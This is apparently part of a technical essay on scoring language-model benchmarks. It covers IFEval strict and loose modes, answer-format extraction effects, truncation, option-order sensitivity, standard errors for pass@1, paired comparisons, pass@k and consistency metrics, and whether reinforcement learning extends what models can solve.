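### Rules for instructions

Each IFEval prompt contains one or more instructions that a program can check, and the harness runs the matching checks on the response instead of comparing it with an answer key. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the test, gives the example of an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If a model puts that sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark bold type make an exact text match fail.

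In strict mode, the checks run on the response as the model wrote it. Loose mode also checks versions with the asterisks, the first line or the last line removed, in every combination, which makes eight versions including the original. An instruction counts as followed if any version passes. This keeps a friendly opening such as "Sure, here it is:" from causing a failure, but it can also pass responses that break the instruction. For example, a response over a word limit may pass once its first line is removed, so Zhou and colleagues recommend loose scores only as a complement to strict ones.

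There is a second choice to make when a prompt contains several instructions. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts on which the model followed every instruction, while instruction-level accuracy is the share of all instructions that it followed. The two choices give four scores for the same set of responses:

| Model | Prompt-level, strict | Prompt-level, loose | Instruction-level, strict | Instruction-level, loose |
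|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.9 | 79.3 | 83.6 | 85.4 |
| PaLM 2 S | 43.1 | 47.0 | 55.8 | 59.1 |

On IFEval, GPT-4 leads PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, by 34 points on the strict prompt-level score and by 28 on the strict instruction-level score. Xu and colleagues report 93.4 for VibeThinker-3B without saying which of IFEval's four scores it is. Some evaluators also add their own rules. In *Jais 2* (2026), a report on Arabic-centred models, a response in the wrong language scores zero however many of the explicit instructions it follows.

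### Partial credit

The NVIDIA team scored IFEval in strict mode. The team gave partial credit on IFEval and puzzles but not in the other three domains, so the headline gains of 54.8 points for puzzles and 14.7 for mathematics are in different units.

Partial credit can even reverse a ranking. Suppose two models respond to four prompts with three instructions each:

| Prompt | Model A follows | Model B follows |
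|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 2 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 4 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| **Partial credit** | **75%** | **83%** |
| **All or nothing** | **75%** | **50%** |

Model B scores 8 points higher than Model A with partial credit and 25 points lower without it. Both rules are valid, since a user who can fix small mistakes by hand might prefer B, while a company that feeds the responses straight into other software would probably prefer A.

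Partial credit never gives a lower score than all-or-nothing marking of the same responses, but it can make a gain larger or smaller. A model that goes from following two of three instructions on every prompt to following all three gains 33 points with partial credit and 100 without it.

### Answers cut off at the limit

If a response reaches the token limit before giving a final answer, the extractor finds no answer and the harness normally marks the response wrong. Excluding such responses from the average would be worse, because a model could then score higher if it failed to finish hard problems.

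The limit matters a lot for reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens on the competition problems described earlier, so a limit of 8,000 would have cut off many of its answers. The mark of 0 also doesn't show whether the model was close to a solution or repeating itself. During NVIDIA's third training run, responses suddenly became longer, mainly because the model repeated its answers and failed to stop. The team then penalized responses that did not end properly, so part of the later improvement may come from finishing within the limit.

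Starting models can hit the token limit much more often than trained ones. In a test of open-ended conversation by Yin and colleagues, 25.6% of responses from the starting model Qwen3-4B-Base hit a limit of 4,096 tokens. After the model was trained on mathematics, 3.2% did.

NVIDIA used a generous 32,000-token window, and Xu and colleagues let VibeThinker-3B write up to its maximum length, but neither team reports how many test responses were cut off at the limit. The reference scores in the VibeThinker-3B table may come from tests with tighter limits.

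### When format passes for ability

NVIDIA's puzzle score has a more serious marking problem. The prompts included an instruction to put the answer between answer tags, and the checker looked for it there. The starting model consistently used `\boxed{}` instead, so it scored badly even on simple algebra and arithmetic, including puzzles it may well have solved. After training, it used the tags and scored highly on these easier tasks.

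Part of the 54.8-point gain is therefore learned formatting. The NVIDIA team acknowledges this and says formatting seems easy to learn, but doesn't measure how much of the gain it accounts for. In *REASONING GYM*, the paper behind the puzzle collection, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) saw something similar. Their training reward, worth 1.0 for accuracy and 0.2 for format, jumped at the start of training, partly because the model quickly learned the format. They left the format points out of their results tables, which is good practice but doesn't help if the checker can't find a right answer.

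Marking the stored responses again would separate the two parts. An evaluator would write one extractor that accepts an answer in tags, in a box or plainly stated in the text, and apply it to both models. The puzzle checker would then mark the extracted answers as before. With $g_{\text{rep}}$ for the reported gain and $g_{\text{fix}}$ for the gain under the new extractor, Lyu defines

$$\text{format gain} = g_{\text{rep}} - g_{\text{fix}}, \qquad \text{format share} = \frac{g_{\text{rep}} - g_{\text{fix}}}{g_{\text{rep}}}$$

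Suppose the starting model solves 50 puzzles out of 100 but uses the tags for only 10 of those answers, while the trained model solves 65 and tags them all. The reported gain, which counts only tagged answers, is 65 − 10 = 55 points. Re-marking to count every correct answer, tagged or not, gives a gain of 65 − 50 = 15 points. The other 40 points, or 73% of the reported gain, come from using the tags more often. These numbers are invented, but outsiders could measure the real ones, since both models and the puzzle generators are public.

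Lyu did this for four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each made up of a starting model and a version trained with reinforcement learning. On three multiple-choice tests outside the subject of the training, the average gain was 22.5 points with extractors copied from public code but 4.0 points with Lyu's extractor, so 82% of the reported gain came from how the answers were formatted. A check in which language models read a sample of the responses, without knowing which model wrote them, gave a share of 77%. When the prompt asked for the answer in a box, the share was still 79%.

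These shares don't carry over directly to NVIDIA's puzzles. Nearly all of the gain Lyu studied came from extractors that look in the box first, and a 32-billion-parameter pair had a format share of only about 2%. The starting model in that pair already used a box nearly every time it was asked for one. For the NVIDIA score, the format share can therefore be anything from almost none to most of the gain, depending on how differently the two models write their answers. That difference was large on NVIDIA's easiest puzzles, so the format share there is probably large too.

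NVIDIA's mathematics gain is much less exposed to this problem because the prompt specified the boxed answer format that the starting model tended to use. Yin and colleagues used a language model to classify the errors of a similar pair of models on MATH-500, and checked every format error by hand. Training raised accuracy from 71.6% to 79.8%. Correct answers in the wrong format fell from 1.8% to 0.6% of responses, and reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 19.6%. Format therefore explains only 1.2 of the 8.2 points gained.

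Another way to measure the effect is to train a copy of the starting model with a reward for format alone. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) uses this control for a training method that rewards a model's confidence in its answers. The method generally beat the format reward, though in some cases the two were about equal. Unlike re-marking saved responses, this control requires an extra training run.

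Training can also make a model worse at following the requested answer format. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a version of GPT-OSS-20B that was trained to reason in Greek and left out the requested answer line in about 70% of its responses to Greek questions. It scored 74.6 in mathematics, against 90.7 for the starting model, but 92.2 on the responses that included the line. Those responses may have been to easier questions, but much of the apparent loss probably came from formatting errors.

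Answering in the wrong format is a fault when the prompt specifies the right one, since any other program given the answer would also fail to read it. But it is a failure to follow instructions, so counting it in a column headed "logic puzzles" is misleading.

### The wording and order of the question

Even with the same extractor and key, the score depends on how the harness presents the question. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, tested this on 20 open reasoning models, including four of the distilled DeepSeek models. They changed one setting at a time and averaged 64 samples per item. The table lists the resulting changes in score, in percentage points:

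| Change | Test | Four distilled models | All 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different version of the problem set | AIME 2024 and 2025 | 0.8–3.9 | 0.3–3.9 |
| Instruction before the question instead of after it | AIME 2024 and 2025 | 0–2.0 | 0–3.0 |
| Option labels in an unusual order | GPQA Diamond | 7.3–12.3 | 5.0–16.0 |
| Right answer at B, C or D instead of A | GPQA Diamond | 3.2–8.6 | 1.1–12.4 |
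| None (same test run again) | all three | 0–1.4 | 0–1.4 |

The AIME versions differ in how they handle diagrams. One problem asks for the number of ways to colour the edges of a small grid and includes a picture of an example. Some versions turn the picture into drawing code that the model can read, and others omit the picture if the problem can be solved without it. Models usually did better with the code. The largest difference, 3.9 points, is a little more than one of the 30 problems.

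The position of the instruction has little effect on scores. For the four distilled models, Zhu and colleagues put the effect below 2 points (one result rounds to 2.0), not far above the change from rerunning the test. Changing the random seed, the number that starts the sampling, also changes scores.

The order of the options has a much larger effect, mostly above 5 points. In this study's standard setting, the right answer always came first, with the label A. Scores fell when Zhu and colleagues moved it to another position, and most models' scores also fell when its position was random. Some public harnesses put the right answer at A by default, which can add several points to a score even if the model is no better at science. With the answer at A, NVIDIA's starting model scored 40.3 on GPQA Diamond, while DeepSeek-AI's official figure is 33.8. Other settings may explain part of that gap.

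The paper's subtitle refers to "strategic overclaiming" by developers, but these experiments show only that the settings can inflate a score, not that anyone chose them for that purpose. If a developer runs every model with the same settings, much of the effect should cancel out, but not all, because some models are more sensitive than others. The effect need not cancel when scores come from different harnesses. In the VibeThinker-3B table, the new model scores 70.2 on GPQA Diamond and Ministral's 14-billion-parameter model scores 71.2. Changing the order of the answer options could easily reverse that difference.

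## How pass@1 is estimated and how large its error is

Once the harness has marked every sample, the evaluator averages the marks. If a benchmark has $n$ items and the model gets item $i$ right in $c_i$ of its $k$ samples, the estimate of pass@1 is

$$\widehat{\text{pass@1}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{c_i}{k}$$

A pass@1 score has some error because new samples would give slightly different counts of correct answers, and a new set of problems could be easier or harder for the model. On a test with 30 problems, such as AIME 2025, this error is often larger than the gap between neighbouring models in a results table.

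### One average, several labels

Some reports call this score avg@k or mean@k, meaning the average over k samples per item. Avg@8 and avg@64 therefore both estimate pass@1, with different precision. Pass@8 is a different, more generous measure, which counts an item as solved if any of eight samples is correct. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs* (Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues, 2026) reports that EngGPT2, a 16-billion-parameter Italian model, had an avg@8 of 42.5% and a pass@8 of 73.3% on AIME 2024.

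Other evaluators take one answer per item at temperature zero, which is called greedy decoding. The result can differ from pass@1 even without any noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of a model whose chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between one third and 1 across true/false questions. Its pass@1 is 67%, but it scores 75% with greedy decoding because it always gives its more probable answer.

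Published scores use a mix of these methods. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) lists the settings behind the AIME 2024 scores of 21 models. The number of samples per item ranges from 1 to 64. Two of the models were sampled 64 times per item at temperature zero, which in principle gives the same answer every time.

Repeated samples only help if they are independent, and reusing a random seed mostly reproduces the same answers. Zhu and colleagues ran the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on three tests, 16 times with each of 16 fixed seeds. In 37 of the 48 combinations of seed and test, the average did not change after the first run.

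### Sampling error and item error

Let $p_i$ be the model's true chance of solving item $i$. Sampling error arises because the evaluator draws only $k$ answers per item. Its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value on this exact test, is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{sampling}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{k}}$$

Items that the model always or never solves add nothing to this sum, and items that it solves half the time add the most.

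Item error comes from the choice of problems. The organizers of AIME 2025 could have set 30 other problems of the same kind, and some of those sets would have suited the model better. With SD for the standard deviation, the item error and the total are

$$\text{SE}_{\text{item}} \approx \frac{\text{SD}(p_i)}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{SE}_{\text{total}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_{\text{sampling}}^2 + \text{SE}_{\text{item}}^2}$$

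Suppose a model always solves ten of 30 items, never solves another ten, and solves the last ten half the time. Its score is 50%, with these errors in percentage points:

| Samples per item | Sampling error | Item error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 7.5 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| 16 | 1.3 | 7.5 | 7.6 |
| 64 | 0.7 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Going from 1 sample per question to 16 cuts the sampling error by three quarters but the total error by only a sixth. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, so with 16 samples per question the interval still runs from about 35% to 65%.

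Greedy decoding would remove the sampling error in this example without making the score more reliable. Each of the ten half-solved items would become a fixed success or a fixed failure. If five became successes and five became failures, SD($p_i$) would rise from 0.41 to 0.5 and the item error from 7.5 to 9.1, which equals the total error of one random run. Partly for this reason, Miller advises evaluators not to lower the temperature just to reduce noise.

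Evaluators don't know the true $p_i$, but they can estimate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the observed shares $c_i/k$ by $\sqrt{n}$. This estimate covers both errors, because the observed shares already include the sampling noise. It is a mistake to treat all $nk$ answers as independent. For VibeThinker-3B's 91.4 on AIME 2025, that assumption would give a standard error of 0.6 points from 1,920 answers. If the model in fact solves some problems every time and the others never, the correct standard error is about 5 points.

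Whether item error matters depends on the claim. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) points out that sampling error is enough if someone cares only about those particular questions. Wang calls sampling error "prediction noise" and item error "data noise". Readers of a results table usually care about mathematical ability, for which the 30 problems are just a sample, so item error usually matters to them too.

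The distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model's scores show how much the choice of problems can matter. With 64 samples per item, Zhu and colleagues measured 31.2% on AIME 2024 and 23.7% on AIME 2025. The sampling error of each score is below 1 point, so more samples would not close the 7.5-point gap. An item error of roughly 7 points in each score could easily produce it. The older problems may also have leaked into the training data, and we can't distinguish between these explanations from the two scores alone.

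The EngGPT2 results fit the formulas well. On AIME 2025, Sassella and colleagues report a score of 30.0% with a standard error of 8.5 points using one sample per item, and 31.7% with a standard error of 7.4 points using eight. These two errors imply that the standard error would still be about 7.2 points with unlimited samples per item.

The same report gives two single-sample scores for EngGPT2 on AIME 2024. The text has 40.0% from a standard run, and the table has 53.3% from a separate run with the same settings. The difference is four problems out of 30. The table implies a sampling error of about 6.6 points per run, so a gap at least this large would appear in roughly one pair of runs in seven.

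Ministral-3-8B is an exception in these tables. It scores 26.7% on AIME 2025 at avg@1, avg@8 and pass@8, with a standard error of 8.2 points each time. These scores can match only if the model solved the same eight problems in every attempt and never solved the other 22. The harness was probably running it at temperature zero, so the seven extra samples added no information.

### How far repeated runs differ

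Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH-500, using 20 seeds. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points between runs and conclude that the score from a single run on a small test is highly unstable.

The conclusion is sound, but the upper figure of 15 points can't be a standard deviation. If a model answers 30 items independently, the standard deviation of its score is at most 9.1 points, which occurs when it has a 50% chance of answering each item correctly. The 15 points are probably the difference between the lowest and highest scores in the 20 runs, which would correspond to a standard deviation of about 4 points. In the paper's main results, with ten runs per model, the standard deviations on AIME 2024 are mostly between 3 and 7 points and never exceed 8.9.

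The reruns by Zhu and colleagues are consistent with this, even though scores changed by at most 1.4 points, because each score was an average of 64 runs. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024, the 62 single runs listed in the appendix range from 20.0% to 43.3%, with a standard deviation of 6.0 points. Averaging 64 such runs divides the standard deviation by eight, to 0.75 points, so two such averages typically differ by about 1 point.

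The running average in the same appendix settles slowly. It was 25.0% after four runs, 28.3% after ten and 32.4% after 24, and it ended near 31%. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small tests, which for this model leaves a sampling error of 1.9 points. Zhu and colleagues calculate that estimating a score to within 1 point of its true value with 90% confidence takes 93 runs on AIME 2024 but only 26 on GPQA Diamond, which has more items. Adding runs does not reduce item error.

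The ± figures in these reports can measure different kinds of uncertainty, so they are not always directly comparable. Hochlehnert and colleagues give the distilled model 28.7 ± 4.8 on AIME 2024, where 4.8 is the standard deviation of single runs. The sampling error of their ten-run average is about 1.5. Sassella and colleagues use ± for a standard error that includes uncertainty from the choice of items.

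### Temperature, top-p and hardware

Some settings change the score that the runs are converging on, so extra samples can't remove their effect. Hochlehnert and colleagues varied three of them:

- **Temperature.** They tried values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and average scores moved by up to 15 points. Higher temperatures generally gave better scores, with more variation between runs.
- **Top-p.** This setting limits the model to its most probable next tokens, just enough of them for their probabilities to add up to p. Average scores moved by up to 8 points, and higher values were generally better.
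- **Hardware.** On five computing clusters with different processors and memory, AIME 2024 scores varied by up to 8 points for one 1.5-billion-parameter model and up to 6 for a 7-billion-parameter one. Processors round numbers slightly differently, and one changed token early in a solution can lead to a different answer.

Part of the hardware effect is probably sampling noise that remains after averaging. With ten runs per cluster and a standard deviation of 6 points per run, the highest and lowest of five averages would typically differ by about 4 points even on identical machines. A real effect of a few points seems likely, but 8 points is probably an overestimate.

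Hochlehnert and colleagues compared two evaluation harnesses on AIME 2024. The distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 26.6% with both, while S1.1-7B scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other. Each score is an average of only three runs, so chance could explain the 4.5-point difference.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend using the best temperature and top-p for each model, which avoids penalizing a model for an unsuitable setting. These settings should not be chosen using the test itself, because the best result will be partly luck. Even if temperature had no effect, the highest average among 11 temperatures, with ten runs at each, would be about 3 points above the model's true score.

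### Comparing two models on the same items

The simplest way to compare two scores is to combine their standard errors:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2}$$

This is right if the models took different tests. If they took the same one, it overstates the error, because a hard set of problems lowers both scores. A paired comparison takes the difference on each item, $d_i = s_{A,i} - s_{B,i}$, where $s$ is the model's average mark on that item, and works out the error of the average difference:

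$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{\text{SD}(d_i)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Model A is the model from the 30-item example. Model B also solves A's ten easy items every time and its ten hard items never. Of the ten items that A solves half the time, B always solves eight and never solves the other two. B therefore scores 60% to A's 50%. With enough samples per item to make the sampling error negligible, the unpaired standard error of the gap is 11.6 points, so B's 10-point lead looks like noise. The per-item differences are zero on 20 items, half a mark in B's favour on eight and half a mark in A's favour on two, which gives a paired standard error of 4.9 points. B's lead is about twice that error, which is borderline evidence that B is better.

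Results tables rarely include marks for each item, so readers usually can't do this calculation. Wang found that, across more than 100,000 pairs of models with one sample per item, the paired standard error was usually close to the standard error of one model's score, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the models' approximate score. The table below uses this formula as a substitute to find the smallest gap that is statistically significant at the 5% level, meaning that two equally good models would differ by more than this only one time in 20.

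| Items | Example | Paired, scores near 50% | Paired, scores near 90% | Unpaired, scores near 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | AIME 2025 | 17.9 points | 10.7 | 25.3 |
| 198 | GPQA Diamond | 7.0 | 4.2 | 9.8 |
| 500 | MATH-500 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 6.2 |

A lead of one or two AIME problems in a single run is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another. In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of research on a training method, Robert and Qader (2026) similarly warn that a 3-point gain from a single run is usually noise.

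More samples per item lower these thresholds, often by a lot. Most of the error in one model's score comes from the items, so averaging samples does little to reduce it. A paired comparison cancels much of the item error and leaves mostly sampling noise, which averaging reduces. In Wang's example, HumanEval with 164 items, the smallest significant gap between two models near 50% is 11 points unpaired, 8 points paired, and 2 to 4 points with both pairing and averaging over many samples. On MATH-500, the item part of the paired error is typically less than half the sampling part, so enough samples would lower the threshold from 4.4 points to about 2.

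These lower thresholds apply only if both models were sampled many times under the same conditions, so they don't apply to the reference scores in the VibeThinker-3B table. The one-point gap between VibeThinker-3B and the 14-billion-parameter Ministral model on GPQA Diamond would be too small to interpret even under identical conditions.

A test can't reliably detect a true difference equal to its significance threshold, because the observed gap will fall below the threshold half the time. Miller therefore calculates the smallest true difference that a test would detect 80% of the time. For 198 items, the result is 13.2 points with one sample per item and 7.5 with ten, assuming evenly spread difficulty and a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' chances of success.

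Both figures are slightly too high because Miller makes an arithmetic slip, using 1/9 for the variance of the item differences when those assumptions give 1/12. The corrected figures are about 12.9 and 6.8 points. The slip also affects Miller's advice that a new test needs about 1,000 items to detect a difference of 3 points. About 730 would be enough, but only if there were no sampling error. Both numbers are far more items than any single year's AIME has.

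### Items that resemble each other

The formulas so far treat items as independent. If several items share a passage or a template, a model that fails one will probably fail the others. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this correlation raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, which produces many versions of the same school mathematics problems by changing details such as the numbers. A score based on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. A standard formula gives the number of independent items that such a test is worth:

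$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (V-1)\rho}$$

Here $V$ is the number of items per template, and $\rho$ measures, from 0 to 1, how similar results are within a template. Qiu estimated $\rho$ to be 0.74.

NVIDIA's logic test has the same structure, with 100 puzzles from each of 96 generators. If its puzzles were as alike as Qiu's problems, the 9,600 puzzles would give a score only as precise as one from about 130 independent puzzles. At a score of 50%, the standard error would be 4.4 points instead of 0.5. The larger error applies to claims about logic puzzles in general, while 0.5 points is still the right figure for claims about those 96 kinds of puzzle.

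### The error of an average over columns

If a developer averages $m$ benchmarks with equal weight, and their errors are independent, the error of the average is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{m}\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{m}\text{SE}_j^2}$$

In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) started from the same distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model as NVIDIA and trained it to criticize its own steps as it solves a problem. They report that its average score on five mathematics tests rose from 41.2% to 48.4%. The standard errors below come from Wang's rule of thumb, which assumes one sample per item, so they are probably somewhat too large.

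| Test | Items | Gain, in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 10.4 | 7.6 |
| AMC 2023 | 83 | 9.4 | 5.5 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 6.7 | 1.8 |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 675 | 6.7 | 1.9 |
| **Average** | | **7.2** | **2.0** |

The largest gain, on AIME 2024, is not statistically significant by itself. The average gain is more than three times its standard error, so the choice of items and luck in sampling are very unlikely to explain it. AIME 2024 has 2% of the items but contributes more than half of the variance of the average, because the average gives all five tests equal weight.

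This calculation leaves out errors that affect every column. All five tests used a limit of 8,192 tokens, under which the starting model scored 17.5% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek-AI reports 28.9% for the same model with a limit four times as high. Some of the gain may therefore come from answers becoming short enough to fit within the limit, and averaging over tests doesn't remove this effect.

The result also comes from a single training run. Training again with another seed would produce a slightly different model, and taking more samples from the first model cannot measure that difference. Xu, Lan and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that one run takes about five days on 16 processors.

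Comparing average scores at least removes the temptation to pick out the best column. If two equally good models take ten independent tests, there is about a 40% chance that at least one gap will be statistically significant at the 5% level.

### The case for error bars

Miller argues that developers should treat an evaluation as an experiment and report the standard error and number of items with each score. The usual practice is to bold the highest score without checking whether its lead could be due to chance.

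An invented example in Miller's paper shows how counting benchmark wins can mislead. A model called Dreadnought beats another called Galleon by 3.1 points on HumanEval and 2.7 points on MGSM, a multilingual mathematics test, but loses by 2.5 points on MATH. Only Galleon's lead on MATH is statistically significant. MATH has 5,000 items, and the paired standard error there is 0.7 points, compared with 2.1 on HumanEval and 1.7 on MGSM.

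Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, agree that scores need error bars but object to using the usual formula for small tests. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the rule of 1.96 standard errors when a test has many items. In their simulations with 100 items, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time. This shortfall is fairly small, but it grows as tests get smaller.

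The formula fails at scores of 0% and 100%, where it gives an error of zero. Sassella and colleagues report "0.0% ± 0.0" for six models on AIME 2024, which implies certainty that these models could never solve an AIME problem. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions that stays between 0 and 100%. With 30 questions, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 11.4% for no correct answers and from 88.6% to 100% for a perfect score.

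Even a correctly calculated confidence interval covers only the sources of error included in the calculation. Wang criticizes the intervals in the paper that introduced the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench because they reflect only the variation between runs. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing (2026) found that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

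Error bars on separate scores can also make a real difference look like noise, because they don't account for the models having been tested on the same items. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models gives intervals of about 7 points either side on HumanEval, which Wang considers far too loose for comparing models. Such intervals also add little information, since anyone can calculate them from the score and the number of items. Developers would help more by publishing the results for each item, ideally with several samples. Other people could then pair these with any other model's results on the same items, and free software such as *evalci* (2026) already does the calculation.

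## What a pass@1 average leaves out

Two models take a test with 30 items, and both have a pass@1 of 50%. The steady model always solves the same 15 items and never solves the rest. The erratic model has a 50% chance on every item. With eight attempts per item, their results are very different:

| | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Right on a single attempt (pass@1) | 50% | 50% |
| Right at least once in eight attempts | 50% | 99.6% |
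| Right in all eight attempts | 50% | 0.4% |

The erratic model has a 0.4% chance ($0.5^8$) of failing an item eight times in a row, and the same chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

A programmer who can run every attempt against good tests would want the erratic model, because at least one of its eight programs will almost certainly work. A company that uses a model for the same tasks every day without checking the answers would want the steady model. It is wrong just as often, but always on the same tasks, so the company can identify those once and give them to a person.

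### Estimating pass@k

The obvious way to estimate pass@8 is to take eight samples per item and see whether any is right, but the result depends heavily on luck. A better way is to take more samples than $k$ and average over all the groups of $k$ they contain. If $c$ of the $n$ samples for an item are right, the estimate for that item is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

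The fraction is the share of groups that contain only wrong answers. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) takes the formula from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), who used it for models that write code.

Suppose a model gets four of eight samples right, and the evaluator wants pass@3. There are 56 ways to choose three samples from eight, and four of those choices contain only wrong answers, so the estimate is 1 − 4/56, or about 93%. The simpler formula $1-(1-c/n)^k$, where $c$ is the number of correct samples and $n$ is the total, gives 87.5% here and is too low on average. For $k$ = 1, both formulas give $c/n$, the ordinary pass@1 estimate.

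When $n$ equals $k$, there is only one group, so each item scores 0 or 1. Yue and colleagues set $n$ to the largest $k$ on each curve, which makes the last point the noisiest.

A large $k$ also rewards guessing. Random guessing has a pass@16 of 99% on GPQA Diamond and a pass@1,024 of 64% on AIME. Models don't guess that blindly, but some of their successes at large $k$ may still come from bad reasoning.

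### Consistency and majority voting

The strictest measure of consistency is the chance that all $k$ samples are right, estimated as $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), a paper on evaluation metrics, writes it as pass^k, which is easy to misread as pass@k. For $k = 3$, the estimate in the example with four right samples out of eight is 4/56, or 7%.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, generalize this to G-Pass@k, which requires at least a share $\tau$ of the $k$ samples to be right:

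$$\text{G-Pass@}k_\tau = \sum_{j=\lceil \tau k \rceil}^{\min(c,k)} \frac{\binom{c}{j}\binom{n-c}{k-j}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Setting $\tau$ = 1 gives the all-correct measure, and setting $\tau$ close to zero gives pass@k. If at least two of the three samples must be correct, the example item scores 50%.

Models with similar average scores can differ greatly in consistency. On a set of AIME problems, OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 60.3%, and DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model scored 62.2% with greedy decoding. On a stricter score that requires all 16 samples to be correct, o1-mini got 15.6% and the DeepSeek model got 31.3%. That twofold difference is hard to dismiss, although both models are old now and a greedy score is not quite the same as an average.

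A table should always report $k$ with the all-correct score, because the score can fall sharply as $k$ grows. A model with a 95% chance of being right on each attempt at an item gets all 16 of 16 attempts right only 44% of the time.

Majority voting takes the most common final answer from several attempts at the same question, so a user can do it without an answer key. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time. With enough samples, the right answer will win the vote if the wrong answers are scattered over many values. But if the model gives the same wrong answer the other 60% of the time, that answer will almost always win, even though pass@8 is 98%.

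Gains from voting are uneven. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that voting raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score on five mathematics tests from 19.6 to 21.1 but lowered its score on Minerva Math from 22.4 to 20.2. The CLR method that Xu and colleagues used for VibeThinker-3B is a weighted vote, so a fair comparison would also apply voting to the other models' answers.

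### Gains on easy and hard items

A rise in pass@1 doesn't show which items improved. In the invented example below, a test has ten easy, ten medium and ten hard items, and two versions of a starting model have each gained 10 points:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60% | 30% | 0% | 30% | 65% |
| Version A | 90% | 30% | 0% | 40% | 65% |
| Version B | 60% | 30% | 30% | 40% | 96% |

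Suppose two versions of a model show the same average pass@1 gain over the starting model. Version A improved only on easy items that the starting model could already solve, while Version B can solve items that the starting model could not. A results table with only pass@1 would not show this difference.

Developers could report a score for each level of difficulty, but they have to sort the items carefully. If they label an item "hard" because the starting model failed it in a few samples, some of those failures will have been bad luck. The hard items will then seem to improve even if the model hasn't changed. Developers can avoid this by drawing fresh samples from the starting model for the comparison.

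### Does reinforcement learning make new problems solvable?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards mostly produces gains like version A's or can also produce gains like version B's. Yue and colleagues compared open models before and after reinforcement learning, using the same prompts and settings and up to 1,024 samples per item. On six mathematics tests, the trained models were ahead at $k$ = 1, but the starting models overtook them when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. Tests of code and visual reasoning showed the same pattern.

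For a more controlled test, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection:

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Pass@1 almost tripled, while the number of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell by about 43. Most of the gain came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss came later.

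On AIME 2024, a starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved only 19 of those 23 and none of the other seven. In a sample of LiveCodeBench problems, one problem became solvable after training and four stopped being solvable.

A model can lose solutions in this way because training reinforces only the correct answers it samples. A rare but correct approach seldom appears among 8 or 16 samples, and it becomes rarer as the model increasingly favours its usual approaches. If the chance of solving an item falls from 2% to zero, that item's pass@1 drops by 2 points and its pass@256 by 99.

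Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the starting models' success. Yue and colleagues removed AIME problems that were easy to guess and read the solutions to the hardest ones that remained. The starting model had solved seven of these, and five of the six clear cases included at least one sound solution. The trained model had at least one sound solution in four of six. These numbers are small, but the code results support the same conclusion, since a program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck.

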